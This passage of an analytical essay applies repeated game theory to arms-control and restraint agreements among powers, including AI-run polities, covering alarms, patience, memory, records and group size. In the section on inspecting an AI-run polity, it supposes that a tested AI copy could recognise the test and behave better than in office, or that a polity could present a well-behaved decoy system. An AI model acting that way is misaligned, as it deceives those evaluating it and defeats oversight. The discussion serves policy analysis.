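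Wolitzky's lectures include a simple scheme of this type. A and B have separate alarms, with the same α and β as before. When a power's alarm rings, that power pays the other 2/(β−α). A would gain 2 by breaching, but its expected payment would also rise by 2, so it has no reason to breach. Honest powers sometimes pay because of false alarms, but they receive such payments equally often, so each still averages 3. If a power refuses to pay, both breach for ever. Paying is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/(1+β−α).

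The table compares the arrangements for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Detection rate β | Lowest δ, shared alarm | Best average payoff, shared alarm | Lowest δ, separate alarms and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 2.96 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 2.78 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 2.50 | 0.96 |
| 2% | none | 1 | 0.99 |

Knowing who committed a breach matters mainly when detection is poor. At a detection rate of 2%, no amount of patience helps powers with a shared alarm, whereas powers with separate alarms can keep full restraint if δ is about 0.99. They would have to be able to afford payments of 200 each, equal to the benefits of restraint over 100 periods. Powers that cannot make such payments can shift future advantages instead, for instance by letting the victim claim asteroids while the suspect waits. Fudenberg and colleagues' theorem implies that the loss from doing so disappears as δ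 approaches 1.

### How much patience can replace detection

A more general question is how much patience a given quality of monitoring requires. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, answer it with two theorems. They measure the detectability of a breach by how far it changes the probabilities of the signals, using a standard statistical distance called the χ²-divergence. For a single alarm this equals

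(β−α)²/(α(1−α)).

With α at 1%, detectability is about 24 if β is 50%, 0.8 if β is 10% and 0.01 if β is 2%.

Their first theorem states that in any equilibrium, a player's average gain from a given kind of breach, if nobody punished it, can be no larger than

√[δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

The payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff per period changes over the course of play. A signal deters breaches only if later payoffs depend on it, so payoffs must vary. If detectability is very small compared with 1−δ, players can do little more than repeat their single-round behavior, which here is mutual breach.

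The limit applies even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and privately tells each player what to do, so the players cannot avoid it by finding a better way to share the same evidence.

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the theorem to a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and the victim −1. A separate report on each player is correct with a fixed probability. Their inequality implies these upper limits on the share of periods in which both can cooperate, with later periods counting for less:

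| Accuracy of each report | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 3% | 28% | 80% | 98% |
| 60% | 79% | 98% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

Extremely patient players might still cooperate nearly always when reports are right only 51% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. Lower accuracy requires much more patience, though, because detectability depends on the square of the reports' advantage over a coin toss. Moving from 60% to 51% accuracy makes that advantage ten times smaller, so 1−δ must be about a hundred times smaller to allow the same amount of cooperation.

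The second theorem shows that players can sustain almost any payoffs that are better for all of them than the one-shot equilibrium if everyone sees a separate, independent signal about each player, no signal is too rare, and detectability is large compared with 1−δ. In a version of the same dilemma with very short periods, an average payoff of 0.9 requires detectability to be at least roughly twice 1−δ, and Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that about 340 times 1−δ is sufficient. The theorems do not settle whether values in between are enough.

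They nevertheless give long-lived polities a clear advantage. With a response time of one year, 1−δ is about 0.18 for a ruler with an effective discount rate of 20% and 0.001 for a polity with a rate of 0.1%. The polity could cooperate on roughly the same terms with about 1/180 of the detectability. When α and β are close, this means the gap between them could be about 13 times smaller. A patient polity can thus tolerate much worse inspection, but only if the signals show who breached.

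### When each power has its own evidence

Powers will not know each other's discount factors exactly, so a useful agreement should work for a range of them. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies strategies that remain an equilibrium at every δ above some threshold. This standard is named after the mathematician David Blackwell, who introduced a similar one for individual decisions. It suits states well because citizens who differ in patience will all approve of such a strategy if each is patient enough.

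The powers can meet this standard if they share an alarm. When α is 1% and β is 50%, following each alarm with three periods of mutual breach deters a breach at every δ above about 0.83, so nobody needs to know the exact value of δ.

Restraint is much harder to sustain when signals are private. Suppose A and B each have an alarm that only its owner can hear, and A's alarm rings. If both were certain to keep restraint, A would know that the alarm is false, and B, unaware that it rang, would still expect restraint. If A starts to punish, B may take this for a breach and retaliate, so A would rather ignore the alarm. But B can foresee this and breach without fear of punishment.

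Players can escape this trap only if A is indifferent between punishing and carrying on, and so is willing to base its choice on the alarm. Theorists have built such equilibria for a known δ. Punishing brings a gain now and a loss later, and the two balance at one value of δ but not at slightly higher or lower values. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore prove that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only outcome that meets their standard is permanent mutual breach, however patient the players are.

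The proof assumes that every signal is always possible and that, given what both powers did, A can infer nothing about B's signal from its own. Real intelligence services often watch the same events, so their errors and successes are likely to be related, and Cavounidis and colleagues leave the general case open. The result also depends on the game. In a version of Chicken, they construct an equilibrium with some cooperation for every δ above about 0.78, even though signals are private.

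To make the evidence public, powers would do better to use instruments whose readings they all receive directly than to rely on each other's reports, because a power may lie about what it has seen. Sugaya and Wolitzky derive a tighter limit on cooperation when a mediator depends on the players' own reports, since an offender can misreport its signals to hide a breach.

### What inspectors also learn

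States could often show their compliance by letting inspectors in, but they usually refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that an agreement must make arming transparent enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side gains too great a military advantage. An inspection that confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it.

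In Coe and Vaynman's model, A can watch B for signs of a secret arms programme and B can choose whether to admit inspectors. Suppose peace is worth 1 a year to A and B combined and δ is 0.99, so that lasting peace is worth 100 in total. Without a deal, a war or an arms race leaves A with 70 and B with 20. An arms programme reduces B's payoff by 0.1 a year, has a 5% chance of success each year and would raise B's prospects to 60 if it succeeded. A deal increases the combined payoff by 10, which A can use to reward B for not arming. Their condition then implies that A needs at least a 15% chance each year of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded.

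Inspections might raise this chance to 50%. B would then comply for a reward of about 3.6, leaving A with about 76.4. But if the inspectors' knowledge raised A's prospects in a conflict from 70 to more than 76.4, A would do better to attack. No deal is possible if every level of inspection is either too weak to deter B or so revealing that it tempts A to attack. Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

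They find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise limited weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

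Some scholars blame domestic politics instead. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off rules out inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic politics can also help, because a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to an agreement by making a rival uncertain about what a state will do. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, and states that had expected deception take a chance on agreements with intensive verification. A state with permanent rulers and fixed goals would rarely create such an opening.

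Inspection can also stop. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, its nuclear treaty with the United States (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). Everyone can see a suspension, so the powers could agree in advance to treat it as an alarm. They would then have to decide how to respond to a power that stops inspections because it fears an attack, as Iraq did.

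An alarm also has no effect unless somebody responds to it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In the shared-alarm game, responding to only one alarm in five reduces both β and α to a fifth. With β at 50% and α at 1%, this raises the critical discount factor from 0.68 to 0.91. Patient powers could still sustain restraint at that level, and tolerant grim trigger relies on similar leniency. Restraint would be much harder to sustain if officials excused real breaches more readily than false alarms, because β would then fall relative to α.

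### Inspecting a polity run by AI

Some breaches would be hard to hide no matter who governed. A launch towards the asteroids gives off heat, and a large data centre uses a lot of electricity. But an outside observer cannot easily tell what the data centre is computing, or whether a mining probe is prospecting or staking a claim. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military uses without giving up the civilian ones. For AI the overlap is nearly complete, since the same chips can be used to design medicines or plan an attack.

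An AI-run polity could do something human governments cannot, which is to give its rivals a copy of the system that governs it. The rivals could test how the copy responds to thousands of tempting situations, and might detect a willingness to breach before any breach took place. MacAskill's proposal for military and police AI loyal to a treaty depends on this kind of inspection.

AI inspectors might also ease the trade-off between transparency and security. A human inspector remembers what they saw on a base, but an AI inspector could examine everything inside a sealed facility, report only whether the polity was complying, and then be erased. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise the chance of detection without improving the other side's prospects in a war. But both powers would have to trust the inspector's design and the facility's seal, because a single hidden channel for leaking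 information would restore the trade-off.

Using many alarms would also help. An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 2% has a detectability of only 0.01. A hundred such alarms with independent errors have a combined detectability of about 1.7. With a single alarm, the same improvement would require 1−δ to be about 170 times smaller. Cheap sensors and AI analysts could make this practical, though analysts that were copies of one model would not have independent errors.

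Testing a copy of the AI that runs a polity also has weaknesses. The polity could hand over a well-behaved system and be governed by another. A copy that recognised a test might behave better than it would in office. Even an honest copy would be dangerous to give away, because rivals could use it to predict the polity's decisions in a crisis, find the worst terms it would accept in a negotiation or search for arguments that mislead it. A working copy would expose the polity's whole way of making decisions, which is much more than a human government exposes when it lets inspectors into its bases. An AI-run polity might therefore have more reason than Iraq did to keep inspectors out, even if it was keeping every promise.

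## What a perfect memory adds

Memory determines how much of the evidence from inspectors and alarms the powers can still use years later. Governments lose part of what they knew as officials retire and files go missing, whereas an AI-run polity could keep every signal it ever received. But a few powers that watch each other closely need very little memory to sustain restraint, so perfect memory adds little in their case.

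To follow grim trigger, the powers need to know only whether anyone has ever breached. In the game of restraint and breach, they can tell this from the last period alone. If both kept restraint, they continue to do so. Otherwise both breach, so the following period also shows that a breach has occurred.

A limited punishment needs only slightly more memory, covering the last two periods. Suppose each power shows restraint if both did so in the last period, or if both breached in each of the last two, and otherwise breaches. A lone breach then leads to two periods of mutual breach, after which restraint resumes. At δ = 0.99, this punishment is enough to deter a breach.

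### Complicated agreements and short memories

Forgetting causes more trouble when the agreed pattern varies. Suppose A and B take turns breaching, with permanent mutual breach as the penalty for any departure, and both remember only ten periods. If someone departed from the pattern ten periods ago and the nine periods since happen to fit it, both should still breach as punishment. But the power whose turn it would be to show restraint can do so while the other breaches. The ten periods they now remember all fit the pattern, so the punishment ends. Changing the rules to allow this escape opens another a period earlier, and so on until no punishment is left.

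Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, solve the problem with signal sequences, which they liken to rituals that the players perform every so often. In this game the signal could be two periods of mutual restraint in a row. Neither power can produce it alone during a punishment, because punishment consists of mutual breach. Once both have seen the signal, they can ignore everything earlier. Sufficiently patient players with finite memories can then come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs, though games with more than two players also need full dimensionality. The memory required depends on how close the players want to come and does not grow as they become more patient. *Repeated games with one-memory* (2009), by the same three economists, shows that one period of memory is enough when players can vary their actions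 finely. They can encode the past in the exact action they choose, as a state might in the last digits of a published budget.

These results assume perfect monitoring. Barlo and colleagues point to an exception that Cole and Kocherlakota found in a Prisoner's Dilemma with noisy public signals. For some parameters, players who always act alike can sustain some restraint with unlimited memory, but only permanent breach with finite memory, however patient they are. A long memory might therefore help powers whose shared alarm doesn't identify the offender.

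Players with long memories can also coordinate in ways that a forgetful opponent cannot detect, according to earlier work described in Mailath and Olszewski (2008), *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*. Suppose A will raid one of two asteroids, and B and C can stop the raid only if both guard the right one. If they choose independently at random, they stop it a quarter of the time. If they both follow a code based on old events that A has forgotten, they always guard the same asteroid and stop it half the time. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (2019) shows that the extent of such coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of the punishers' memory (here, B and C's) to the target's (A's). Two AI-run polities could have this advantage over a human state, but they could also get it by talking in private.

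### When records matter

Records become important when powers rarely meet the same partner twice, as might happen among thousands of colonies. The victim of a breach may never meet the offender again, so others have to punish the offender, and they know only what its record shows. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) models a very large population in which players meet at random and see only each other's records.

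A record that shows only a power's own actions may not be enough to sustain restraint. With the payoffs used here, breaching gains 2 against a partner who keeps restraint and 1 against a partner who breaches. A power willing to give up 2 to protect its record would also give up 1, so it would keep restraint even towards partners known to have breached. A power unwilling to give up 2 would breach even against partners with good records. In both cases, a power's record would not affect how others treat it, so it would have no reason to keep restraint. Clark and colleagues prove that permanent breach is then the only strict equilibrium, in which every power strictly prefers the action its strategy prescribes.

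The solution is to record what each player's partner did as well. A player who breaches against a restrained partner is then in bad standing, but breaching against a partner who also breaches can count as justified punishment. With such records, nearly everyone can cooperate if players live long and recording errors are rare. Simpler records are enough if players can punish an offender by refusing to deal with them. Players gain nothing by refusing a reliable partner, so others don't need to know why a player refused.

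Long response times also make records important. A memory of two periods is short in the theory, but it spans 400 years if rivals need 200 years to detect a breach and respond. The officials who decide on the punishment would have to rely on records that nobody alive had helped to write. An AI-run polity could have an advantage here even when the agreement is simple.

Old data may also expose a breach that nobody could identify at the time. Suppose sensors record an unexplained launch, and better analysis reveals 30 years later who was responsible. If powers can count on such discoveries, a 30-year delay is short enough in the basic game to deter a power with an effective discount rate of 1.5% a year, but far too long to deter a ruler with a rate of 20%. Better archives would therefore mostly restrain powers that are already patient.

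### The cost of never forgetting

A permanent record also preserves mistakes. Suppose players in a large society live for 10,000 periods on average, and in each period a player in good standing has a 0.1% chance of entering bad standing through a recording error. If bad standing lasts for life, only about 9% of players are in good standing at any time, even though nobody has cheated. If it ends after ten periods of punishment, about 99% are in good standing. In one of their proofs, Clark and colleagues make bad standing last long enough to deter breaches but short enough to keep most players in good standing.

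Lenders face a similar choice about old bankruptcies. If they forget quickly, borrowers have less reason to avoid default, but a borrower whose default is never forgotten has nothing left to strive for, according to an American Economic Association research summary. The economists Elul and Gottardi find that the best law requires some forgetting if, among other conditions, borrowers are patient enough. According to the Philadelphia Fed, they also argue that a government has to impose it, because no lender would willingly ignore information. Powers with no government above them would have to write an expiry date for old offences into the treaty and trust one another to respect it.

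People forgive readily when they know that mistakes happen. In the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8, and the other player saw the resulting move but not the intended one. A player who cooperated gave up some points, and the other player received between 1.5 and 4 times as many.

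At the lowest of these ratios, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, and participants cooperated 32% of the time. At the higher ratios, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. When the researchers ran the game at the highest ratio without errors, participants kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 42% of cases, compared with 66% when one move in eight was an error. They resumed cooperation after punishing in 19% of cases without errors and 32% with them.

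Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people had used and simulated how well each would do against that mix. The table gives some results for the highest ratio and an error rate of one move in eight.

| Strategy | Estimated share of players | Expected points per game |
|---|---|---|
| Defect after two defections in a row by the partner | 20% | 29.7 |
| Defect for ever after three rounds in a row with a defection | 11% | 29.2 |
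| Copy the partner's last move | 7% | 29.0 |
| Grim trigger | 4% | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 23% | 21.0 |

Players who waited for a second defection before retaliating earned high payoffs, and this requires remembering more than the last move. In the games with errors, 65% of participants used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with 28% in games without errors. Here a longer memory helped people forgive, because they could tell an isolated lapse from a pattern.

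The most common of these lenient strategies is not an equilibrium, however, because a partner can defect every second round without ever triggering the punishment. Almost nobody in the experiment exploited this, but an AI-run polity looking for weaknesses in a treaty probably would. To prevent this, a treaty could count breaches over a longer period, with a limit that allowed for honest errors. The games also lasted only about eight rounds, so they show little about grudges that last for generations. FORRT, which catalogues replications, lists one replication of the study, from 2016, which succeeded.

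### Why reputations fade

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that a power with a spotless record over a thousand years need not have a lasting reputation to protect, even if everyone remembers every signal. In the paper's basic model, a long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and see all earlier public signals. The opponents think the long-lived player may be committed to a fixed action, such as unconditional restraint, or may be an ordinary player pursuing its own interest.

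Suppose A is an ordinary player with a reputation for being committed. If the others expect even an ordinary A to keep restraint, an alarm tells them nothing about A's type, so A can breach without damaging its reputation. They must therefore expect an ordinary A to breach sometimes. But then alarms ring more often than they would for a committed player, and the others eventually learn that A is ordinary.

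This can take a very long time, because each alarm has little effect on a strong reputation. Suppose the others are 99.99% sure that A is committed, and the alarm has a false-alarm rate of 1% and detects half of all breaches. Even if they expect an ordinary A to breach every time, one alarm lowers their confidence only to about 99.5%. So A is tempted to breach now and then, and those breaches eventually reveal that it isn't committed.

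The result requires imperfect monitoring. If every breach is visible, a single one can destroy A's reputation, and A's fear of this can preserve the reputation forever. Better detection can therefore preserve a reputation where a longer memory cannot. Cripps and colleagues also extend the theorem to two long-lived players under some further conditions, which makes it a closer match for relations between powers.

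Restraint can outlast a reputation for unconditional goodness. The theorem covers reputations for behaviour that an ordinary player would not find worthwhile in the long run. Once the others know that A is self-interested, they can still deter it by threatening punishment, if A is patient enough and they can detect breaches well enough.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a continuing source of uncertainty, such as occasional changes in the player's type. Elections and successions create this uncertainty in human states, because each new government has to show what it is like. An AI-run polity that preserved its goals perfectly would lack this uncertainty, so it would eventually have no reputation for unusual virtue to protect unless it actually was unusually virtuous.

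### Private archives and shared records

Even if A's archive is complete, it can serve as a common basis for punishment only if B has the same record and each knows that the other has it. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that an apparent breach enters A's records but not B's. If any recorded breach triggers permanent punishment, there is a 63% chance that such an entry will have triggered it within 1,000 years. If only the last two years count, there is a 99.8% chance at any given time that A's and B's records for those years agree.

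According to Mailath and Olszewski, Mailath and Morris proved a general result of this kind. Strict equilibria that depend only on a limited number of recent periods survive when public signals become slightly private, but those that depend on the whole past typically do not. The result requires that the powers still receive nearly the same signals. When signals are private and independent, the results on Blackwell equilibria are much less encouraging.

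Records can also be false. In *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) consider records that list only a player's own actions and find that strict equilibria cannot support cooperation if players can erase their records. Digital archives are easy to alter as well as to copy, and a polity that resets its AI systems to keep their goals stable would depend on its archive for everything it knew about its rivals. Anyone who could edit the archive could make the polity punish an innocent power or forgive a guilty one.

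The powers could keep a joint log, with a full copy in each capital, and regularly publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. They would have to renew the fingerprints whenever the fingerprinting method began to look weak, which would probably happen many times in 10,000 years. The fingerprints would reveal later tampering but not entries that were false from the start, which is another reason to rely on shared instruments.

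Forgery is a particular danger when one power accuses another of a decades-old breach, because the accuser has had years to fabricate evidence and the accused may no longer be able to disprove it. The powers could agree to accept only data that the joint log already held at the time of the alleged breach. This would protect them against later forgeries, but a real breach that only one power's private sensors had recorded would go unpunished.

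## The number of powers

Most of the calculations so far involve two powers, but an agreement about space might need three, ten or fifty. Adding powers often makes cooperation harder, as Oye expected, but the critical discount factor can rise, level off or fall, depending on what each newcomer adds.

### How the threshold changes

Suppose a power loses c in each period it keeps restraint, and its restraint produces a total benefit B, which all n powers share equally. A power that breaches avoids this loss and produces no benefit. If everyone keeps restraint, each gets B − c. A lone breacher gets its share of what the others produce, which is (n−1)B/n. If everyone breaches, each gets 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma if c is less than B but more than B/n.

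Under grim trigger, restraint is self-enforcing when

B − c ≥ (1−δ)(n−1)B/n,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (nc − B)/((n−1)B).

With c = 1 and B = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33 for two powers, 0.50 for three and 0.63 for ten. It never exceeds c/B, about 0.67, because a breach saves at most c, while continued restraint is always worth B − c.

Now suppose each power's restraint gives every power a fixed benefit b, so that the total benefit grows with n. Replacing B with nb gives

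δ ≥ (c − b)/((n−1)b),

which falls towards zero as n grows. The gain from a breach is always c − b, but each new power adds b to what the breacher stands to lose.

Competition for a single prize has the opposite effect. If n powers share a prize equally each period, and a lone breacher can take all of it once before the sharing ends for good, restraint requires δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Number of powers | Total benefit fixed (B = 1.5) | Benefit to each power fixed (b = 0.75) | Lone breacher takes the whole prize |
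|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

A ban on self-replicating weapons might resemble the middle column, since one power's restraint can protect fifty others as well as two. An agreement to leave a particular group of asteroids alone is closer to the last column. With a response time of one year, patient powers would meet even the highest of these thresholds. However, the long-lived polity whose rivals need 200 years to respond has a δ of 0.82, which is high enough for five powers to share a prize but too low for six.

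### False alarms in a large group

These thresholds assume perfect monitoring. If each power instead has its own alarm, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per period, the chance that a period passes without one is 97% for three powers and 61% for fifty. If a single alarm ended restraint for good, restraint would last about 34 periods on average among three powers, but only two or three among fifty.

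Deterrence also weakens, because a power that expects restraint to collapse soon has little to lose by breaching. In the example with B = 1.5, suppose each alarm detects half of all breaches. If any alarm ends restraint for everyone, more than 23 powers cannot sustain restraint, however patient they are. Fifty powers could sustain it if they ended restraint only when three alarms rang in the same period, but they would need a δ of about 0.995.

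Fines like those in the two-power scheme with separate alarms work much better. With a fine of about 2 per alarm, a δ of 0.80 is enough for any number of powers. After a false alarm, a power pays one fine, and restraint ends only if somebody refuses to pay, which everyone can see.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, proved that this contrast holds generally when each player's conduct is subject to some independent error. If all players' future payoffs rise and fall together, 1/(1−δ) must grow almost exponentially with the number of players to deter breaches at all. A collective punishment deters a player only if that player's conduct has a reasonable chance of triggering it. In a large group, any test of collective conduct that one player can easily tip will often punish honest groups too. If the test rarely punishes honest groups, a single player hardly ever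 changes the result, so the punishment has to be enormous.

Targeted punishment needs information about each player. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the total with channel capacity, C, which is the most that the public signal can reveal per period about what all the players did. In any equilibrium, the average gain that players could get from an unpunished breach is at most a constant times

√[δ/(1−δ) × C/n].

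The constant depends on the amount of error and the range of payoffs. The formula resembles their earlier limit but uses information per player, C/n, instead of the detectability of a breach.

Without errors, a signal that shows only whether anyone has breached can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because each player's breach changes the signal. With independent errors, the information required grows in proportion to n. If the powers watch only a total, such as the amount of debris in orbit, 1−δ must therefore fall at least as fast as 1/n. It need not fall if a separate sensor monitors each power, because C then grows with n.

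An inspectorate with a fixed budget falls between these cases. Suppose it audits five randomly chosen powers per period and always finds a breach if it audits the offender. In the example with B = 1.5, fines then require a δ of 0.58 with five powers, 0.95 with 50 and 0.995 with 500. Each tenfold increase in membership requires 1−δ to be roughly ten times smaller. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that random audits like these are close to the best use of scarce information. The gap between their necessary and sufficient conditions grows only with the logarithm of n.

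Quebec's maple syrup cartel is an example of a large group that relies on targeted sanctions. It has more than 7,000 producers and checks their sales. Producers who break its rules risk searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. But the government authorizes this cartel, so it has an enforcer that independent powers would lack.

Powers with poor sensors can sometimes identify an offender by comparing their losses. *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau 2012) models players who can talk freely but see only their own payoffs, which any neighbour's breach changes. If a player suspects two neighbours, a third player who deals with only one of them can reveal which is responsible by reporting whether it was harmed too. A folk theorem holds if and only if no two players have the same neighbours, apart from each other. It fails when everyone affects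 everyone else, because then nobody can clear a suspect. If a breach harmed all powers at once, they would therefore need direct evidence of who was responsible.

### Powers that never cooperate

A large group is also likely to include at least one member that breaches whatever the others do. If each power independently has a 5% chance of being such a member, a group of three has an 86% chance of including none, while a group of fifty has an 8% chance. An agreement among fifty powers that collapses after any breach would therefore have at least a 92% chance of collapsing.

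If the powers tolerate a few bad apples, ordinary powers could imitate them. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that the temptation to do so destroys cooperation in large anonymous groups (*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, 2020), and extended the result to groups whose members can recognise each other (*Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, 2023). If bad apples do better than ordinary members, an ordinary member gains by imitating them, unless one more bad apple would noticeably change how the group behaves. In a group of a thousand with about fifty bad apples, a fifty-first makes little difference, even if everyone sees every action.

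Their measure of how detectable this imitation is runs from 0 to 1. With a 5% chance of a bad apple, it is about 0.90 for three powers, 0.26 for fifty and 0.06 for a thousand. The result is therefore more worrying for thousands of colonies than for a handful of great powers.

Large groups can still cooperate if they can hold a defector's payoff below the group's average. Voluntary payments to members who cooperate are not enough, because they only move money within the group, and a defector gains by neither cooperating nor paying others. Fines work if the group can collect them by force. The fines in the alarm scheme above were voluntary, so a defector would refuse to pay and the agreement would collapse. A large group would need to be able to seize a defector's assets or exclude it from something valuable.

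Exclusion also has limits. In one example, players meet in pairs and can refuse to help partners with a bad record. Helping lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. If each act of help also gives every other player more than 1, uncooperative players gain so much from others' cooperation that refusing to help them is not enough punishment. Powers could deny a violator trade or technology, but they could hardly deny it the benefits of a peaceful solar system.

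### When it is easier to forgive

Punishment may also fail because the punishers don't want to carry it out. If each participant in an embargo loses something by joining, and the embargo works almost as well when any one of them stays out, each would rather leave it to the others. Fudenberg and Maskin's bonus for punishers can solve this problem, but the powers then have to monitor who is punishing as well as who has breached.

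In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) studied a different obstacle, that the punishers might collectively prefer to forgive. He analysed an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which countries can renegotiate after a breach. Grim trigger can deter breaches among any number of patient countries, but it does not survive renegotiation. Barrett therefore used a period of penance, as in the two-power case, in which the offender exercises restraint while all the other countries breach.

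In the version where each country's restraint gives every country b, the punishers get b each during that period. If they forgave the offender at once, they would get nb − c. They prefer to punish only if b ≥ nb − c, or

n ≤ 1 + c/b.

With c = 4 and b = 3, at most two countries can sustain full cooperation, although 150 countries would each gain 446 if they all cooperated. With c = 149 and b = 1, all 150 can sustain it, but each gives up 149 for a net gain of only 1. So large groups can cooperate fully only when cooperation achieves little. More patience would not help, because Barrett already assumes that countries hardly discount the future.

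This limit allows only two powers in the middle column of the table, where adding powers made restraint easier under grim trigger. If the total benefit is fixed instead, the limit is B/(B−c), which equals three when B = 1.5.

Barrett also considered countries that always honour the treaties they sign. Their reliability doesn't raise the limit when b is fixed, because countries can refuse to sign. With c = 4, b = 3 and five countries, two sign and the other three benefit without contributing. An AI-run polity unable to break its word could still stay out of an agreement and benefit from others' restraint.

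The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has nearly universal membership. Barrett explains that industrial countries would have gained enough from a ban to adopt one alone, so the treaty added little. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and he credits this threat with deterring free riders.

Barrett's limit on the number of powers depends on which punishments a treaty allows. Suppose there are 150 powers, with c = 4 and b = 3, and that after a breach only one other power may breach, for one period, while the rest continue their restraint. The offender gained 1 from its breach and now loses 3. The punisher gains 1, so it does not want to forgive. Barrett considers and rejects such schemes because the 148 bystanders also lose 3 each. They would rather forgive the offender, and could easily pay the punisher to agree.

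*Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) applies Farrell and Maskin's weaker test, under which one unwilling party can block forgiveness. Under this test, an efficient agreement among all countries is always possible if δ is high enough. Whether patience can sustain a large agreement therefore depends partly on whose consent is needed to forgive a breach. A treaty could specify this but might not be able to enforce it.

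Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, avoid the problem with a rule that responds to a shortfall by raising the offender's next target and lowering everyone else's, so that the total stays at its best level. Suppose three countries each promise to cut emissions by 10 units and one cuts only 7. With a compensation factor of 2, its next target is 14 and the others' targets are 8 each. The other countries gain from this, so they have no reason to forgive the offender. Heitzig and colleagues prove that no group of players can profit by departing from the rule or persuade the rest to change it.

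The proof requires that players can vary their contributions freely, that everyone knows what each player contributed, and that marginal costs are equal across players. A market in emission permits could equalize those costs. A total ban on space claims would not qualify, because a power that already claims nothing cannot claim less. A yearly limit on launches could qualify, with an offender's allowance passing to the other powers.

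In Barrett's model, more countries can cooperate when cooperating costs more, and the number that do so does not depend on the size of the group. Few experiments test these predictions. For *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004), Helland and Hovi designed a laboratory experiment to match the model closely and found very little support for either prediction. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 2013 finding by Camera, Casari and Bigoni that larger groups cooperated less, and call for experiments comparing targeted with collective sanctions. Barrett's limit may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave. It could fit AI negotiators better if they calculate and renegotiate as the model assumes, but these experiments cannot show that.

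### What counts as one power

An AI-run polity could copy its governing system, give copies to new colonies or split in two, so it could partly choose how many players there are. In game theory, a player is whatever pursues one set of payoffs with one strategy. A thousand copies can therefore act as a single player if they all pursue the same outcome for the world, but they are a thousand players if each pursues the best outcome for its own colony, however similar their code.

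Copies with a shared goal may need no threats to cooperate with each other. If k of the n powers value one another's payoffs as their own, one power's restraint is worth kB/n to them together, which exceeds the cost c when k/n is above c/B. In the example with B = 1.5, such powers would show restraint even in a single round if they made up more than two-thirds of the total, though the rest could still exploit them.

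A polity can also split to avoid punishment. Suppose it creates a branch that is independent on paper, has the branch commit the breach, and takes the gain. If the others punish only the branch, the polity loses only a fraction s of what it would lose under full punishment, where s is the branch's share of the polity's stake. In the original two-power game, the critical discount factor then rises from 0.5 to 1/(1+s), which is 0.91 if the branch holds a tenth of the stake and 0.99 if it holds a hundredth. To prevent this, the other powers would need to hold the polity responsible for any branch it controls, which requires knowing whether a colony that claims to have broken away really has.

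Giving each power an equal share would create another reason to split. If one of three equal members divided itself into ten, it would hold ten of twelve shares. A treaty could prevent this by dividing each founder's share among its successors, but a genuine split would still add a player with its own interests. In the example where Barrett's limit was exactly three, the punishment would no longer be credible with a fourth independent power.

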